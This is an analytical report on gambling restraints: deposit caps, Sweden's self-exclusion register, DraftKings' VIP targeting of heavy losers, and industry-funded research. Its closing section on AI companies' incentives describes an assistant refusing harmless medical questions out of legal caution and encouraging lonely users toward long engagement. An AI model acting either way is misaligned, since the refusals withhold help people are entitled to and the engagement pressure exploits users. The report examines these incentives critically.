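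The pandemic that prompted the cap also makes its effect hard to isolate. Sports events stopped, Sweden's casinos closed and many people's incomes changed, all of which affected how much people gambled online. A rise or fall in losses during those 16 months would therefore not prove whether the cap worked. Swedish law now requires customers to set a limit but no longer fixes a maximum. A company has to contact anyone who sets a limit above 10,000 kronor a month (about €880).

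Since 2022, the Swedish state-owned operator Svenska Spel has kept a much tighter cap for 18- and 19-year-olds, who can deposit no more than 1,000 kronor (about €90) a month. The company itself estimates that the cap helped reduce the share of this group with potentially harmful gambling from 9% to 3%. If it judges harmful gambling partly by spending, however, a spending cap would lower that figure automatically. Teenagers who reached the limit could also gamble with another company.

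### What caps achieve inside the market they cover

The Dutch figures show that a cap can quickly make very large losses rare on licensed sites. These losses became rarer still over time, and by the second half of 2025 only 0.6% of accounts lost more than €1,000 in a month. Those accounts brought in 15% of revenue. No voluntary tool in the earlier trials was nearly as effective at reducing large losses. The cap also applied to people who would never have set a realistic limit themselves, which is the main advantage of making a limit mandatory.

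Whether Dutch gamblers lose less in total depends on how much money moved to unlicensed sites. Licensed revenue fell 16% between September 2024 and May 2025, to about €100 million a month, so gamblers were losing roughly €19 million a month less on licensed sites. If unlicensed sites were taking €89 million a month by late 2025, and their revenue had grown by 23% in line with the searches, they would have gained about €17 million a month, offsetting nearly all of that saving.

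The newest estimates instead imply that losses fell on both licensed and unlicensed sites. Licensed online revenue was lower in 2025 than in 2024, yet the licensed share of total losses rose from 54% to 59%, so losses on unlicensed sites must have fallen even faster. The pessimistic calculation is probably too gloomy, because it relies on search figures that the regulator now distrusts and it treats all of the growth as an effect of the new rules. Total losses have therefore probably fallen, but nobody can yet estimate well by how much.

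Even a real fall in total losses could hide greater harm to some people. If a cap saves 100,000 gamblers €50 a month each but drives 1,000 others to unlicensed sites where they each lose an extra €2,000 a month, total losses fall by €3 million a month. The 1,000 are much worse off, and licensed companies cannot see those losses. Surveys of harm would help, but the Dutch ones do not yet show an improvement. In spring 2025 the research firm Ipsos found that 9% of online gamblers scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, the same as a year earlier, while the shares at low and moderate risk had risen slightly. About half of the twelve months covered by the 2025 survey came before the new rules, so the survey was too early to be a fair test.

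Many Dutch politicians now favour a single limit across all licensed companies, as in Germany. That would stop people from avoiding the limit by moving to another licensed site, but not by moving to an unlicensed one. Groothuizen expects the number who switch to unlicensed sites to depend on how high the limit is. Someone with four accounts can now deposit €2,800 without a check, so a shared limit of €700 would restrict them much more than the present rule. A shared limit would therefore protect the heaviest gamblers most if they stayed with licensed companies, but it would also give them the strongest reason to switch to unlicensed ones.

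## Surveys and clinic records of people who exclude themselves

National self-exclusion registers block a person from all licensed gambling companies at once, so studying the people on them shows how often they turn to unlicensed companies instead. These people also asked for the restraint, unlike customers who reach a legal cap.

### How Sweden's register works

Sweden opened its national self-exclusion register, Spelpaus ("gambling break"), on 1 January 2019 as part of a new licensing system. A government agency, the Swedish Gambling Authority (Spelinspektionen), runs it, so people can join without visiting a gambling site. According to *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020), people identify themselves electronically and choose an exclusion of one, three or six months, or an open-ended one of at least twelve months. Licensed operators, online and offline,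 must check the register whenever someone wants to gamble and turn away anyone on it. They also may not send excluded people direct marketing. The register does not cover lottery tickets bought in shops or the small casino tables in some restaurants.

Nobody can leave Spelpaus, Sweden's self-exclusion register, early. The Swedish Gambling Authority (2023) reports that some people contact it when the urge to gamble is strong, but it has no power to release them. It argues that such a power would encourage people to keep second-guessing their decision. Protection is weakest when the exclusion ends. Shorter exclusions expire automatically, and someone with an open-ended one can cancel it after a year and gamble the same day. One person told the regulator that, on the day their exclusion ran out, they gambled away 1.4 million, including the money for a house and a company.

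Requiring electronic identification makes it hard to register someone else for a gambling ban, but it can also prevent people who need the register from using it. Focus Gaming News' *Swedish ombudsman upholds complaint over gambling self-exclusion system* reports that a person without an electronic ID asked for a ban in summer 2024 and waited about a month. The ombudsman criticised the regulator for this.

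Sweden's self-exclusion register held 48,105 people at the start of 2020 and 99,426 in October 2023. Spelinspektionen's *Årsredovisning 2025* gives 134,484. Growth has since stalled, at least briefly. According to SoloAzar's *Swedish gambling market sees 5.1% growth with USD 776.88 million turnover*, just under 138,000 people, or roughly 1.6% of Swedish adults, were on the register at the end of June 2026, 0.7% fewer than three months earlier. By comparison, fewer than 1,000 people a year are diagnosed with gambling disorder in Sweden, according to Tjernberg, Helgesson and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*. The register has grown partly because people with open-ended exclusions stay on it until they cancel.

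Estimates of public awareness of Spelpaus differ widely. In the regulator's 2022 survey, 62% of people knew of it, compared with 32% in a survey by Sweden's public health agency. Awareness is much higher among online gamblers. In 2023, about three-quarters knew of the register but had not used it, and just over a tenth had used it.

### Who signs up

Spelpaus mainly attracts people in trouble, unlike the deposit limits in the Australian betting records. In May 2020, Håkansson and Widinghoff surveyed 997 members of a web panel who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year. Of the 65 who had used Spelpaus, 40% scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, compared with 7% of the others. Spelpaus users were also more likely to have played online casino games in the past year (89% against 34%). But only about 28% of those scoring 8 or more had ever used the register.

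British figures are similar. The Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* reports a survey of 1,007 online gamblers, 9% of whom had at some point signed up to GAMSTOP, the British register. Among those scoring 8 or more, 38% had signed up. National registers therefore reach a much larger share of people with serious problems than of other gamblers, but most people with serious problems do not sign up.

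In early 2023 the Swedish regulator asked people joining Spelpaus for their main reason. Of the 5,835 who answered, 60% said they had trouble limiting their gambling, 14% wanted to stop receiving gambling adverts, and 3% were joining because someone close to them wanted them to. Others said a friend or relative had a gambling problem. Tjernberg and colleagues interviewed one woman who had excluded herself partly to stop a family member from gambling on her accounts, and another person who needed an exclusion to apply for debt relief.

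Many people decide quickly to exclude themselves. Of those who answered a second question, 41% had considered it for a day or less. This doesn't fully fit the idea that people restrain themselves when calm. Some of Tjernberg's interviewees acted after winning a large sum and gambling it away, when they were probably not calm. A binding exclusion can preserve a decision made in a brief moment of regret, unlike a limit the person could lift the next morning.

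### How many gamble anyway

In the 2020 survey, 25 of the 65 people who had excluded themselves (38%) said they had gambled during the exclusion. They reported which games they had played, but not whether the operator had a licence, so 38% is not necessarily the share who used unlicensed operators, although it is often read that way, including by Tjernberg and colleagues. Nine of the 25 had played land-based lotteries, which the register does not cover, so some of them may only have bought lottery tickets in a shop.

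Thirteen of the 25 had played online casino games. A licensed casino should have refused them, so they probably used an unlicensed site or another person's identity. These 13 were 20% of everyone who had excluded themselves, but a few more may have placed online bets that the register should have blocked.

Tjernberg and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 49% had gambled while excluded. They again describe this as unlicensed gambling, but that description is wrong for the 2020 figure and may also be wrong for this one. The apparent rise from 38% to 49% could also be chance, since the first figure comes from only 65 people and its 95% interval runs from about 27% to 50%.

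The regulator's larger survey gives a similar result. In spring 2023, 607 people who were or had been on the register answered it, and 41% said they had gambled while excluded. The regulator again asked about the type of game, and assumed that anyone who reported casino games, slots or betting online had mostly used unlicensed companies. On that basis, it estimated that 37% of all respondents had done so. It acknowledges that some may have used a licensed site with another person's login.

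Among respondents who had joined because they had trouble limiting their gambling, or because someone close to them wanted it, 53% had gambled. The regulator gives a figure of 88% for those who mainly wanted to avoid adverts. These figures cannot both be right if the overall figure is 41%, because these two groups alone would bring it to about 46%. The 88% is probably the share of that group who did *not* gamble, which would fit the total and make more sense.

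Online casino games were the most common way of gambling while excluded in both surveys. They accounted for 52% of those who gambled in 2020. The 2023 figure was 71%, but it included slots. The increase may not reflect a real shift towards casino games, because the two surveys differed in how they recruited people and grouped the games.

Clinic records give the highest figure for gambling despite self-exclusion and the best information about licences. Håkansson and Åkesson (2022), in *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling*, reviewed the notes of people who sought treatment at a gambling clinic in southern Sweden between January and September 2021. Of 74 patients with usable notes, 60 had excluded themselves, 3 had not, and the notes for the other 11 did not cover self-exclusion. Among the 60 who had excluded themselves, 41 (68%) had gambled anyway.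 Håkansson's professorship receives funding from Svenska Spel, the state-owned gambling operator, which had no role in the study.

Of those 41 patients, 28 (47% of all 60) had gambled on unlicensed websites while excluded. Another nine had either gambled under someone else's identity or visited unlicensed venues, and the notes did not show what the other four had done.

| Source | People who had excluded themselves | Gambled while excluded | Where they gambled |
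|---|---|---|---|
| Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020 survey | 65 frequent online gamblers | 38% | Not asked; about half of them played online casino games |
| Håkansson and Åkesson, 2021 clinic records | 60 patients | 68% | Mostly unlicensed websites |
| 2022 survey cited by Tjernberg and colleagues | – | 49% | Described as unlicensed operators |
| Swedish Gambling Authority, 2023 survey | 607 current and former users | 41% | Not asked; the regulator infers mostly unlicensed sites |

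### What these percentages can hide

The clinic figure is a poor guide to the whole register because people whose exclusion worked have less reason to seek treatment. Suppose 1,000 people exclude themselves and 300 of them gamble anyway. If 10% of those 300 and 2% of the other 700 later come to a clinic, it will see 30 people who gambled and 14 who did not. In this clinic group, 68% gambled while excluded, compared with 30% of all 1,000.

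The regulator's survey probably has a milder form of the same bias. It recruited people partly through the websites of a gambling helpline and support organisations, and 38% of respondents had sought professional help. Almost half had also been on the register for more than a year, which gave them more time to relapse. Some respondents may have hidden their gambling out of embarrassment, which would push the figures the other way. In its March 2025 report on unlicensed gambling, the Swedish Gambling Authority (2025) states that most people on the register do not gamble at all while excluded. This is probably true, but the authority cites this same survey as evidence.

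All these studies count people who gambled at least once, so a man who used to play every night and slipped twice in a year counts the same as a man who moved his nightly habit to an unlicensed site. The difference affects how much money the group loses. Suppose 100 people each lost 5,000 kronor a month before joining, and 41 of them still gamble. If those 41 lose half as much as before, the group's losses fall by about 80%. If they lose as much as before, the group's losses fall by 59%. They would have to lose almost two and a half times as much as before to cancel out the saving.

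That calculation probably overstates the register's effect, because it assumes that all 100 people would otherwise have kept gambling as before. Regression to the mean and selection both make that unlikely. The people who break their exclusion may also have been the heaviest gamblers already. None of these studies measured how much people lost before and during an exclusion, so they cannot show how much money the register saves.

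### What a broken exclusion may still achieve

Someone who breaks an exclusion may still be better off for having made it. Håkansson and Widinghoff describe a study by McCormick and colleagues in which scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index improved after a period of self-exclusion. People who broke their exclusion also improved, though less than those who kept to it. This is consistent with exclusion helping both groups, but the evidence is weak because regression to the mean could produce the same improvement.

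Tjernberg and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had used Spelpaus and who had a gambling problem or thought they were at risk of one. The interviews suggest how exclusion might help. Six of the 15 had gambled on foreign sites while excluded, but the group described many benefits. Some felt calmer because they no longer had to decide each day whether to gamble. One man said he could relax because "you have given away the control to something else". Others said their families trusted them more, or that the break had made them think seriously about their gambling. One man had gone back to betting on horses, but now spent only about 96 kronor a week.

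So an exclusion can interrupt a habit and remove the easiest ways to gamble, even for people who sometimes get round it. But the 15 participants had answered adverts on social media, and those who found the register useful may have been keener to talk about it. One woman said the register gave a false sense of security to people who gamble on sites outside the system. Eleven participants had used Spelpaus at least twice, so one exclusion was often not enough.

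Exclusion could make things worse for some people, because someone who would have gambled with a licensed company may instead use an unlicensed one that offers none of the same protections. The surveys cannot show how often people end up worse off, because they did not record whether those who moved to unlicensed sites lost more there than before.

Several interviewees wanted a slower return to gambling, such as a notice period of one to three months, or a phone call as the exclusion ended. They also wanted treatment or support during the exclusion, but were reluctant to look for it themselves. In the regulator's survey, only 20% of people wanted a helpline or similar service to contact them when they joined, and 59% did not. A call might still work, because people may dislike the prospect of a call more than the call itself. Most of the Swedish gamblers who answered a survey after an unrequested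 call from their operator viewed the call favourably.

### Why people leave the licensed market

People who have excluded themselves turn to illegal sites because licensed companies won't take their bets. In focus groups for the Gambling Commission, they said the main attraction of these sites was being able to gamble at all. One man was looking for "someone who would take my money right now". Payment methods that got round a block on their bank account sometimes added to the appeal. They tended to know more about regulation than other gamblers, but rarely thought about licences or risks when the urge to gamble came.

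The Commission describes a 50-year-old woman it calls Harriet, who scored 16 on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, twice the threshold for problem gambling. She started with online bingo on her boss's recommendation and moved on to casino games, borrowing on credit cards as her losses grew. Her daughter helped her join GAMSTOP, and her sister took over her bank accounts for a while. With two months of the ban left, she wanted to play slots immediately and soon found sites that would let her. Some ejected her mid-game, miscalculated her winnings or made it hard to withdraw money. She now distrusts these sites, but they still call and email her.

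Other people in the focus groups also described heavy marketing from illegal companies. Some of these companies advertised that they were outside the national register, apparently because they saw people who had just excluded themselves as promising customers. One woman changed her phone number several times, but the companies still found her.

In Sweden, just over half of the respondents to the regulator's 2023 survey had received direct gambling marketing while excluded, though it was not clear who had sent it. Some may have come from charity lotteries, which do not have to use the self-exclusion register. The regulator had also received information that might indicate that unlicensed companies approach people immediately after they join it. If so, joining the register could expose people to new temptation.

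Spelinspektionen's *Marknadsföring för olicensierat spel* (2026) reports that Swedish customers searching for casinos outside the register find hundreds of marketing sites that steer them to unlicensed companies. Many of these sites reach thousands or tens of thousands of Swedish visitors, then disappear within a few months and are replaced by new ones. It is often hard to tell who runs the sites.

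Even so, most people who use unlicensed sites are not on the register. In the Swedish regulator's surveys, the share who had excluded themselves was 25% in 2023 and 11% in 2024. In the 2024 survey, 19% of people who had gambled on unlicensed sites said they did so for better bonuses, and 19% for better chances of winning. Others wanted different games, other ways to pay, or to avoid identifying themselves. A small number had been restricted by licensed companies, and the regulator thinks they bet very large sums elsewhere.

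Some people leave the licensed market without meaning to. In the 2024 survey, 22% of those who had used an unlicensed site said they hadn't known whether it had a licence. According to Spelinspektionen's *Allmänheten om spel 2025* (2026), only about 30% of people can tell whether a company is licensed. Better information could help them, but it would do little for someone like Harriet, who didn't care who she was gambling with.

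Spelinspektionen's *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026) reports a newer survey, with only 53 answers on why people used unlicensed sites. Self-exclusion was the most common specific reason, but by only one answer. It had seven answers (13%), while better chances of winning and games missing from the licensed market had six each (11%). The most common answer overall, at 23%, was no particular reason.

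The same publication estimates that 84% of the money in Sweden's competitive gambling market went to licensed companies in 2025, down from 85% in 2024. This share, known as channelisation, is a poor measure of a self-exclusion register because it can fall even when the register reduces gambling. Suppose that of every 1,000 kronor Swedes lose, 840 go to licensed companies and 160 to unlicensed ones. People who used to lose 50 of those kronor with licensed companies then join the register and lose 20 on unlicensed sites instead. Total losses fall to 970 kronor, but the licensed share also falls, from 84% to about 81%.

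The Swedish regulator accepts part of this argument. It wrote in 2025 that drawing all unlicensed gambling back to licensed companies is not necessarily appropriate, particularly for people who have gambling problems or have excluded themselves. The aim for these people is that they stop gambling altogether.

That requires restraints that work outside the licensed companies. Software that blocks gambling sites on a person's own devices already exists, but a third of Swedes who had joined Spelpaus because of trouble limiting their gambling had never heard of such tools. In 2023 the regulator proposed letting people who join the register also request a block on payments to unlicensed companies. Banks and other payment firms would check the register and refuse the transfer. The regulator wants this to be optional, because a stricter exclusion might discourage some people from joining.

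## Undercover tests and company records on conflicts of interest

Gambling companies run most of the restraints described so far, and they earn less when those restraints work. The trials measured how customers responded to a message or a limit, but rarely recorded what else the company was sending them at the time. Journalists have investigated this by opening accounts, interviewing former employees and following customers who lost heavily.

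### A reporter bets like a problem gambler

In spring 2026, Jake Pearson, a reporter at the American nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, spent ten weeks imitating a problem gambler on DraftKings, one of the largest sports betting apps in the United States. Professional bettors, recovering addicts and addiction specialists advised him. *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) describes how he moved from $40 bets to $1,500 bets, placed 64 bets on tennis in two hours, and played 500 rounds of blackjack in a weekend.

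About a week in, the reporter lost $1,800 in one night by chasing his losses with bigger bets. The next day DraftKings invited him to try out for its VIP programme, which gives favoured customers bonuses, perks and a personal host. Full membership took three weeks and about $6,000 of losses, according to *DraftKings closes reporter's account after investigation* (Pearson, 2026). His first safety prompt also came after he had lost thousands of dollars, but it was required by law, not triggered by his betting. He clicked "I Understand" and carried on.

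He told Marketplace's *Are sports betting apps doing enough to help problem gamblers?* (2026) that he lost a net $10,700 from a budget of $22,000. DraftKings counted 32 responsible gaming notices over his 70-odd days of betting, while he counted 14 pop-ups in the app. Novaknown's *DraftKings Gave a VIP $1,250 in Betting Credits After a Gambling Cool-Off* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that the company's figure includes emails sent to every customer. On 7 May DraftKings showed him a safety video, and hours later it used the words "Bet, settle, repeat!" to promote rapid baseball bets.

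In June Pearson took a three-day cool-off, which kept him out of his account. The promotions eased immediately afterwards, but less than a week after the break ended, he offered to deposit $5,000 and his host added $1,250 in betting credits. Nothing prevented the company from encouraging him to bet again once the break was over. Ohio's regulators have since proposed limiting when betting apps can advertise to people who use such tools, according to *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (Pearson, 2026).

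DraftKings defended its handling of the account. Lori Kalani, its chief responsible gaming officer, said the system "worked the way it was supposed to", and the chief executive, Jason Robins, said he was "pretty proud" of it. Kalani also said that Pearson's betting had never triggered a manual review, and cautioned against drawing conclusions about other customers. If the system worked as intended, it is meant to let a customer chase losses, lose $10,700 in ten weeks and take a break without any employee having to review the account. Some customers can afford such losses, but a company can't know which ones without checking.

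When Pearson asked whether DraftKings ever cuts people off, Kalani replied, "We do it all the time." The company would not say how many people it cuts off. That number would be informative only if we also knew how many customers bet in similar ways, since a thousand closures a year could cover most of the people in serious trouble or a tiny fraction of them.

DraftKings closed Pearson's account months after he had stopped betting, and sent him a cheque for the remaining 94 cents. Tupikova (2026), in *DraftKings Closes Account of ProPublica Reporter*, reports that the closure came on the day he sent the company questions about regulators' scrutiny. DraftKings gave no reason, so the link with his questions is at most a plausible guess.

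### What one account cannot show

Pearson's test had no comparison account. Another customer who lost the same amount without chasing losses might have received the same invitation, so DraftKings may have been rewarding losses rather than signs of addiction. A stronger test would have 50 people chase their losses and 50 others bet the same total steadily, then compare the invitations and warnings each group received. At Pearson's rate of loss, that test would cost about $1.1 million. ProPublica is instead asking customers to share their betting histories, which is much cheaper, though people with a grievance may be more likely to volunteer.

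A reporter spending his employer's money also cannot reproduce an addiction. *He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, December 2026) describes a real customer, Joe Early, a restaurant manager in his late twenties. Over two years he bet more than $1 million and lost more than $100,000, along with his home, jobs and relationships. Soon after he joined, a DraftKings representative contacted him three times to invite him to try the VIP programme.

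Early increased his betting to reach the programme's second-highest tier, and in doing so crossed thresholds that DraftKings says it uses to identify potential problem gamblers. The company rewarded him with steak dinners, trips and a chance to play on the Boston Celtics' court. As he ran short of money to bet with, he found the prospect of free credits harder to resist. Pearson could not have felt this pressure, because he was never going to run out of his own money.

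DraftKings sent Early nearly 300 responsible gaming messages, but he doesn't remember any of them interrupting his betting. That is about one message every 2.4 days over two years, compared with one every 2.2 days for Pearson, who received 32 notices in 71 days. If the company counted them the same way, the two men received warnings at about the same rate, although one lost almost ten times as much as the other. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the number of messages had little to do with how much danger a customer was in.

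Early is still one person, and ProPublica chose him because his story ended badly. Lawsuits describe other extreme cases, but these have the same weakness and give only one side's account. Front Office Sports describes a complaint by a woman named Fischer, who says she made 446 deposits, nearly five a day, totalling more than $208,000 in about three months after DraftKings upgraded her to VIP status.

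State rules may not catch such a pattern. According to Defector, an American sports site, New Jersey requires a freeze and a prompt when a customer's deposits reach $2,500, but no further freeze no matter how much the customer deposits afterwards.

### A few customers supply most of the revenue

These cases matter commercially because heavy losers are a large part of the business. An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an unnamed study in which 5% of sports gamblers generated 86% of the industry's revenue. In the Netherlands, 3.9% of accounts supplied 74% of online revenue before the 2024 rules. In Britain, one company took 83% of its deposits from the 2% of customers in its VIP scheme, according to Gambling Commission figures that the Guardian obtained in 2020.

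Concentration on this scale makes the most useful restraints the most expensive ones. Taking the 5% and 86% figures at face value, suppose a restraint cuts people's losses by 30%:

fall in revenue if it works on the top 5% = 0.86 × 0.30 ≈ 26%

fall in revenue if it works on everyone else = 0.14 × 0.30 ≈ 4%

A company could therefore sincerely support tools for ordinary customers, at little cost, and still have a strong reason to avoid anything that works on the customers who lose the most.

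American lawmakers have asked for better figures, with little success. In August 2026 three members of Congress asked FanDuel, DraftKings' main rival, about its VIP rewards, including whether it sent promotions to people who had been losing and had tried to cut back. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers accuse FanDuel of 'promoting addiction' amid battle over VIP promotions*, FanDuel replied that it extensively reviews customers' betting history before offering VIP status and had spent $158 million on responsible gaming in 2025, but it did not directly answer many of the questions. *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that DraftKings later told lawmakers that it does not target likely losers but withheld its loss and revenue figures. Neither company has given the share of its revenue that comes from VIP customers. FanDuel's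 $158 million is hard to judge without knowing what it bought or how many customers lost less because of it.

Former employees have described how DraftKings decides whom to encourage. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) quotes a New York Times investigation in which a former data analyst, Jayden Butts, explained a model he had tested on casino customers. Each week it used a person's recent activity to score their "elasticity", or how strongly they responded to promotions. DraftKings then marked people with below-average scores for fewer incentives. The aim was to find customers whose extra losses would exceed the cost of the bonus. If a $20 bonus leads someone to lose another $50, the company gains $30.

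The company can make that calculation without knowing or caring who is addicted. But someone who cannot resist an offer will tend to score highly, so the model could direct bonuses to problem gamblers without anybody intending it. This may explain how Robins can call the claim that DraftKings targets losing gamblers with gambling problems "completely false" (Gonzalez, 2026, *DraftKings CEO Says New York Times Has Been Writing 'Slanderous' Stories*), while former employees describe a system that could have that effect. Kalani compares the tools to the marketing that other companies use. However, two former employees told the Times that they had warned that such targeting could exploit problem gamblers and were told not to add protections.

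Another DraftKings team built a model to predict which customers might develop a gambling problem. One member, Jake Shannin, said even simple rules did better than guessing. The team was due to present its work to company officials in early 2025, but the meeting was cancelled on the day it was scheduled, and the project ended. Kalani said leaders had decided together not to use predictive technology for this purpose because it "wasn't evidence-based".

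"Better than guessing" is a low standard, and a poor model would flag many people who are fine. That would be a good reason not to close accounts automatically, but a weak reason not to phone people, because a mistaken call does little harm. Even a screen as rough as the Norwegian one based on high loss limits would probably be good enough for deciding whom to phone.

Britain's Gambling Commission can demand a company's internal records when it makes enforcement decisions. In March 2020 it announced that Betway would pay £11.6 million over its treatment of seven high-spending customers, one of whom had deposited more than £8 million and lost more than £4 million in four years. In March 2023 it announced that William Hill's companies would pay £19.2 million. They had let one new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without checks, and had accepted bets from 331 people who had excluded themselves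 from a sister brand, Mr Green. These failures happened under stricter rules than most American states impose. The published cases don't show how often companies fail, because the Commission publishes them when something has gone wrong.

Penalties discourage this only if a company's expected loss from being caught exceeds its gain. If one customer is worth £4 million and the company expects a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed £20 million. Threats to a licence may matter more. After the reports about DraftKings, Louisiana's regulator postponed renewing the company's five-year licence and gave it a four-month permit while investigators look into the issues.

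### Customers who win

Sports betting companies restrict some winning customers quickly and without being asked. How Gambling Works' *Why Professional Gamblers Act like Addicts* is by a professional bettor who had three accounts restricted within a week in early 2022. One account had a limit of $50 per bet. Such a cap is as binding as any deposit limit, but it protects the company rather than the customer.

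Some professional bettors respond by imitating problem gamblers. They place long-shot bets that a skilled bettor would normally avoid. One runs a program that logs in to his accounts between 2 and 4 a.m., and another requests withdrawals, then reverses them. A third claims that setting a deposit limit and then removing it keeps an account unrestricted for longer, because companies don't expect skilled bettors to use such tools.

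These are anecdotes, and professionals may be wrong about what works. The writer has since added that most companies probably target customers who are likely to lose a lot over time, which is correlated with addiction, rather than targeting addicts on purpose. He also said that making bad bets will certainly help someone become a VIP, while logging in at 3 a.m. may or may not.

Companies can also identify winners more easily than people in trouble. A skilled bettor often gets better odds than those available just before the game, and a company can see this after a modest number of bets. Harm depends on income, debts and family life, most of which the account doesn't record. A company also loses only a little revenue if it wrongly restricts an ordinary customer as a suspected winner, but it may lose a great deal if it wrongly restricts a wealthy customer as a suspected problem gambler. So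 even with equally good evidence about both, a company that wants to maximise revenue would act on weaker suspicion against winners.

### When restraint pays the company

The industry argues that it has no interest in ruining people, since customers who can afford to play will stay for years. Executives call responsible gaming integral to their companies' long-term success. The argument has some force. Someone who loses £50 a month for ten years brings in £6,000, as much as someone who loses £2,000 a month for three months and then has nothing left. The first customer is also less likely to complain, sue or appear in a newspaper.

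Whether restraint pays depends on how much longer it keeps a customer. Leaving aside running costs and the lower value of future money, it pays only if:

(time as a customer with restraint ÷ time without it) > 1 ÷ (1 − cut in monthly losses)

Among customers whom staff reached in the Norwegian trial, phone calls reduced theoretical loss by about 23% compared with no contact. A company would break even if the customer stayed about 1.3 times as long (1 ÷ 0.77), so someone who would have left after two years would have to stay for about 31 months. To break even on a 90% cut, the company would need the customer to stay ten times as long.

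Few people in any group of the Norwegian trial left within a year, so the calls can't have kept many customers from leaving in that time, and Norsk Tipping probably gave up revenue. As a state-owned monopoly, it could do so more easily than DraftKings. A company with competitors also risks that a restrained customer will move to a rival and lose the money there instead.

The industry's argument is therefore strongest for customers heading for sudden ruin, who could keep playing for years if they gambled a little less. It is weak for people who can afford to lose heavily for a long time, and it fails for people who should stop gambling. A former FanDuel employee told CBS News that colleagues said they knew what they should do, but "we don't want to slow them down from placing a bet".

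### Who pays for the research

The same companies also supply much of the evidence on restraints. Norsk Tipping, Paf and an Australian industry body helped to fund studies described earlier, and bwin supported the research on its own deposit limits. Michael Auer, an author of many of the studies of messages and breaks, founded Neccton, which sells player-tracking software to operators. He and Niklas Hopfgartner, who has worked at Neccton, helped to evaluate the kind of tool it sells.

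Some company-funded trials have produced unflattering results, including those of Paf's prompts and Norsk Tipping's quizzes. Random assignment and preregistered plans also make results harder to manipulate. Companies have more influence over what gets tested. A trial of a new menu or message is easy to approve because it costs little and may improve the company's reputation. Randomly assigning customers with heavy losses to a low limit would be far more informative, but might cost the company millions.

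Companies also control the data. Outsiders usually can't repeat an analysis without permission, and a researcher who publishes a result the company dislikes may worry about losing access. Some findings have still held up across different teams and companies. In both the Finnish and British sign-up trials, prompts led more people to set limits but did not clearly reduce spending. The result for phone calls is less certain because the Swedish follow-up was not randomised.

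In April 2025 Britain replaced gambling companies' voluntary donations with a compulsory levy, a fifth of which is set aside for research. Companies no longer choose whom to fund, but they still hold the records. Regulators that collect betting data themselves, as the Dutch one does, can avoid this problem, and so can banks, as in the Danske Bank trial.

### How AI companies are paid

AI companies don't directly earn money from a user's losses, so their incentives depend on how they charge. Many charge in several ways at once.

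| Source of income | If the user takes a break | If the assistant refuses or delays a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Company saves computing costs, but the user may be likelier to cancel | No direct effect |
| Fee for each use | Company loses fees | Company may lose a fee |
| Advertising | Company shows fewer adverts | An advertiser may lose a sale |
| Commission on sales | Little direct effect | Company loses or waits for its commission |

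Unlike heavy gamblers, heavy users of an AI assistant can be unprofitable if they pay a flat subscription. Suppose a user pays $20 a month and each conversation costs the company two cents in computing. Then 300 conversations a month cost $6 and 2,000 cost $40, so the company would save money by suggesting that the heavier user take a break. But people who use an assistant a lot are probably also less likely to cancel and more likely to upgrade.

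AI companies have also shown that they can impose binding limits when doing so saves money. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits on its paid plans, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. These limits manage computing capacity rather than protect users from themselves. Like the caps on winning bettors, they show that the main obstacle to restraining customers is not technical.

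Advertising is closer to the gambling model, because every extra conversation is a chance to show another advert. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026 and says that they do not influence its answers. It has also said that it cares less about time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came for. In the same statement, it says that it tracks whether people return, because that suggests the product is useful. Frequent return could also mean that someone finds it hard to stay away. A company that tracks only returns could not tell such users from those who find the assistant useful, just as a bonus model based on expected losses does not distinguish enthusiasts from addicts.

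Fear of lawsuits can push an AI company the other way, toward refusing. Suppose 10,000 people ask whether they can safely take two common medicines together. The answer helps 9,999 of them, but one misreads it, is harmed, and wins $1 million in court. The legal cost averages $100 per question, far more than the company earns from answering. If each of the others valued the answer at $200, they would gain about $2 million in total, but hardly any of that would reach the company. People who are refused unnecessarily rarely sue, so refusing may be cheaper for the company even when answering would do more good.

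Competition limits this, because people may leave an assistant that refuses too often. Even so, one company could restrain users too much in some cases and too little in others. Its assistant might refuse to answer a brief medical question, where the legal risk is obvious, but allow or encourage a lonely user to talk for hours, where the harm is gradual and hard to prove.

### Making assistants owe loyalty to their users

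In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) proposes that conversational AI systems should meet the standard of a fiduciary, someone legally required to act in another person's interests. Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers have such duties because their clients depend on expertise they cannot easily check. A fiduciary can make honest mistakes but must be loyal, which rules out profiting at the client's expense without consent, and must disclose conflicts of interest.

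Erickson argues that assistants take on similar responsibilities when companies design them to seem attentive and to act as advisers. If a lender funded an assistant, it would have to disclose this to a user asking about business loans. If the conflict were serious enough, the assistant might decline to advise at all. It would also have to protect private information, and the company could not pursue engagement at the expense of the user's wellbeing. Someone who asked about gambling could still get an answer, perhaps with a warning or a helpline number if they showed clear signs of a problem.

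Erickson gives two replies to the objection that an assistant is a tool, like a hammer, and nobody expects loyalty from a tool. A hammer doesn't advise people about every part of their lives, and the legal duty could fall on the company anyway. The second reply is better because courts can order a company to pay damages or change its product. It would make more sense to base the duty on whether people rely on an assistant's advice than on how human it seems, because a company could make its assistant sound mechanical and still steer users towards whatever pays the highest commission.

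Companies may also say that such a duty is impractical or would hold back the technology. Erickson points out that law firms and medical practices could have said the same, yet they manage. The comparison is limited because a court can examine how one lawyer treated one client, whereas an AI company's design choices slightly affect millions of conversations. The best evidence of disloyalty would probably be internal experiments. A company's records could show, for example, that it tested two versions of an assistant and released the one people used more, knowing that it left them worse off. Courts and regulators would need access to such records, and DraftKings and FanDuel have so far largely withheld theirs from Congress.

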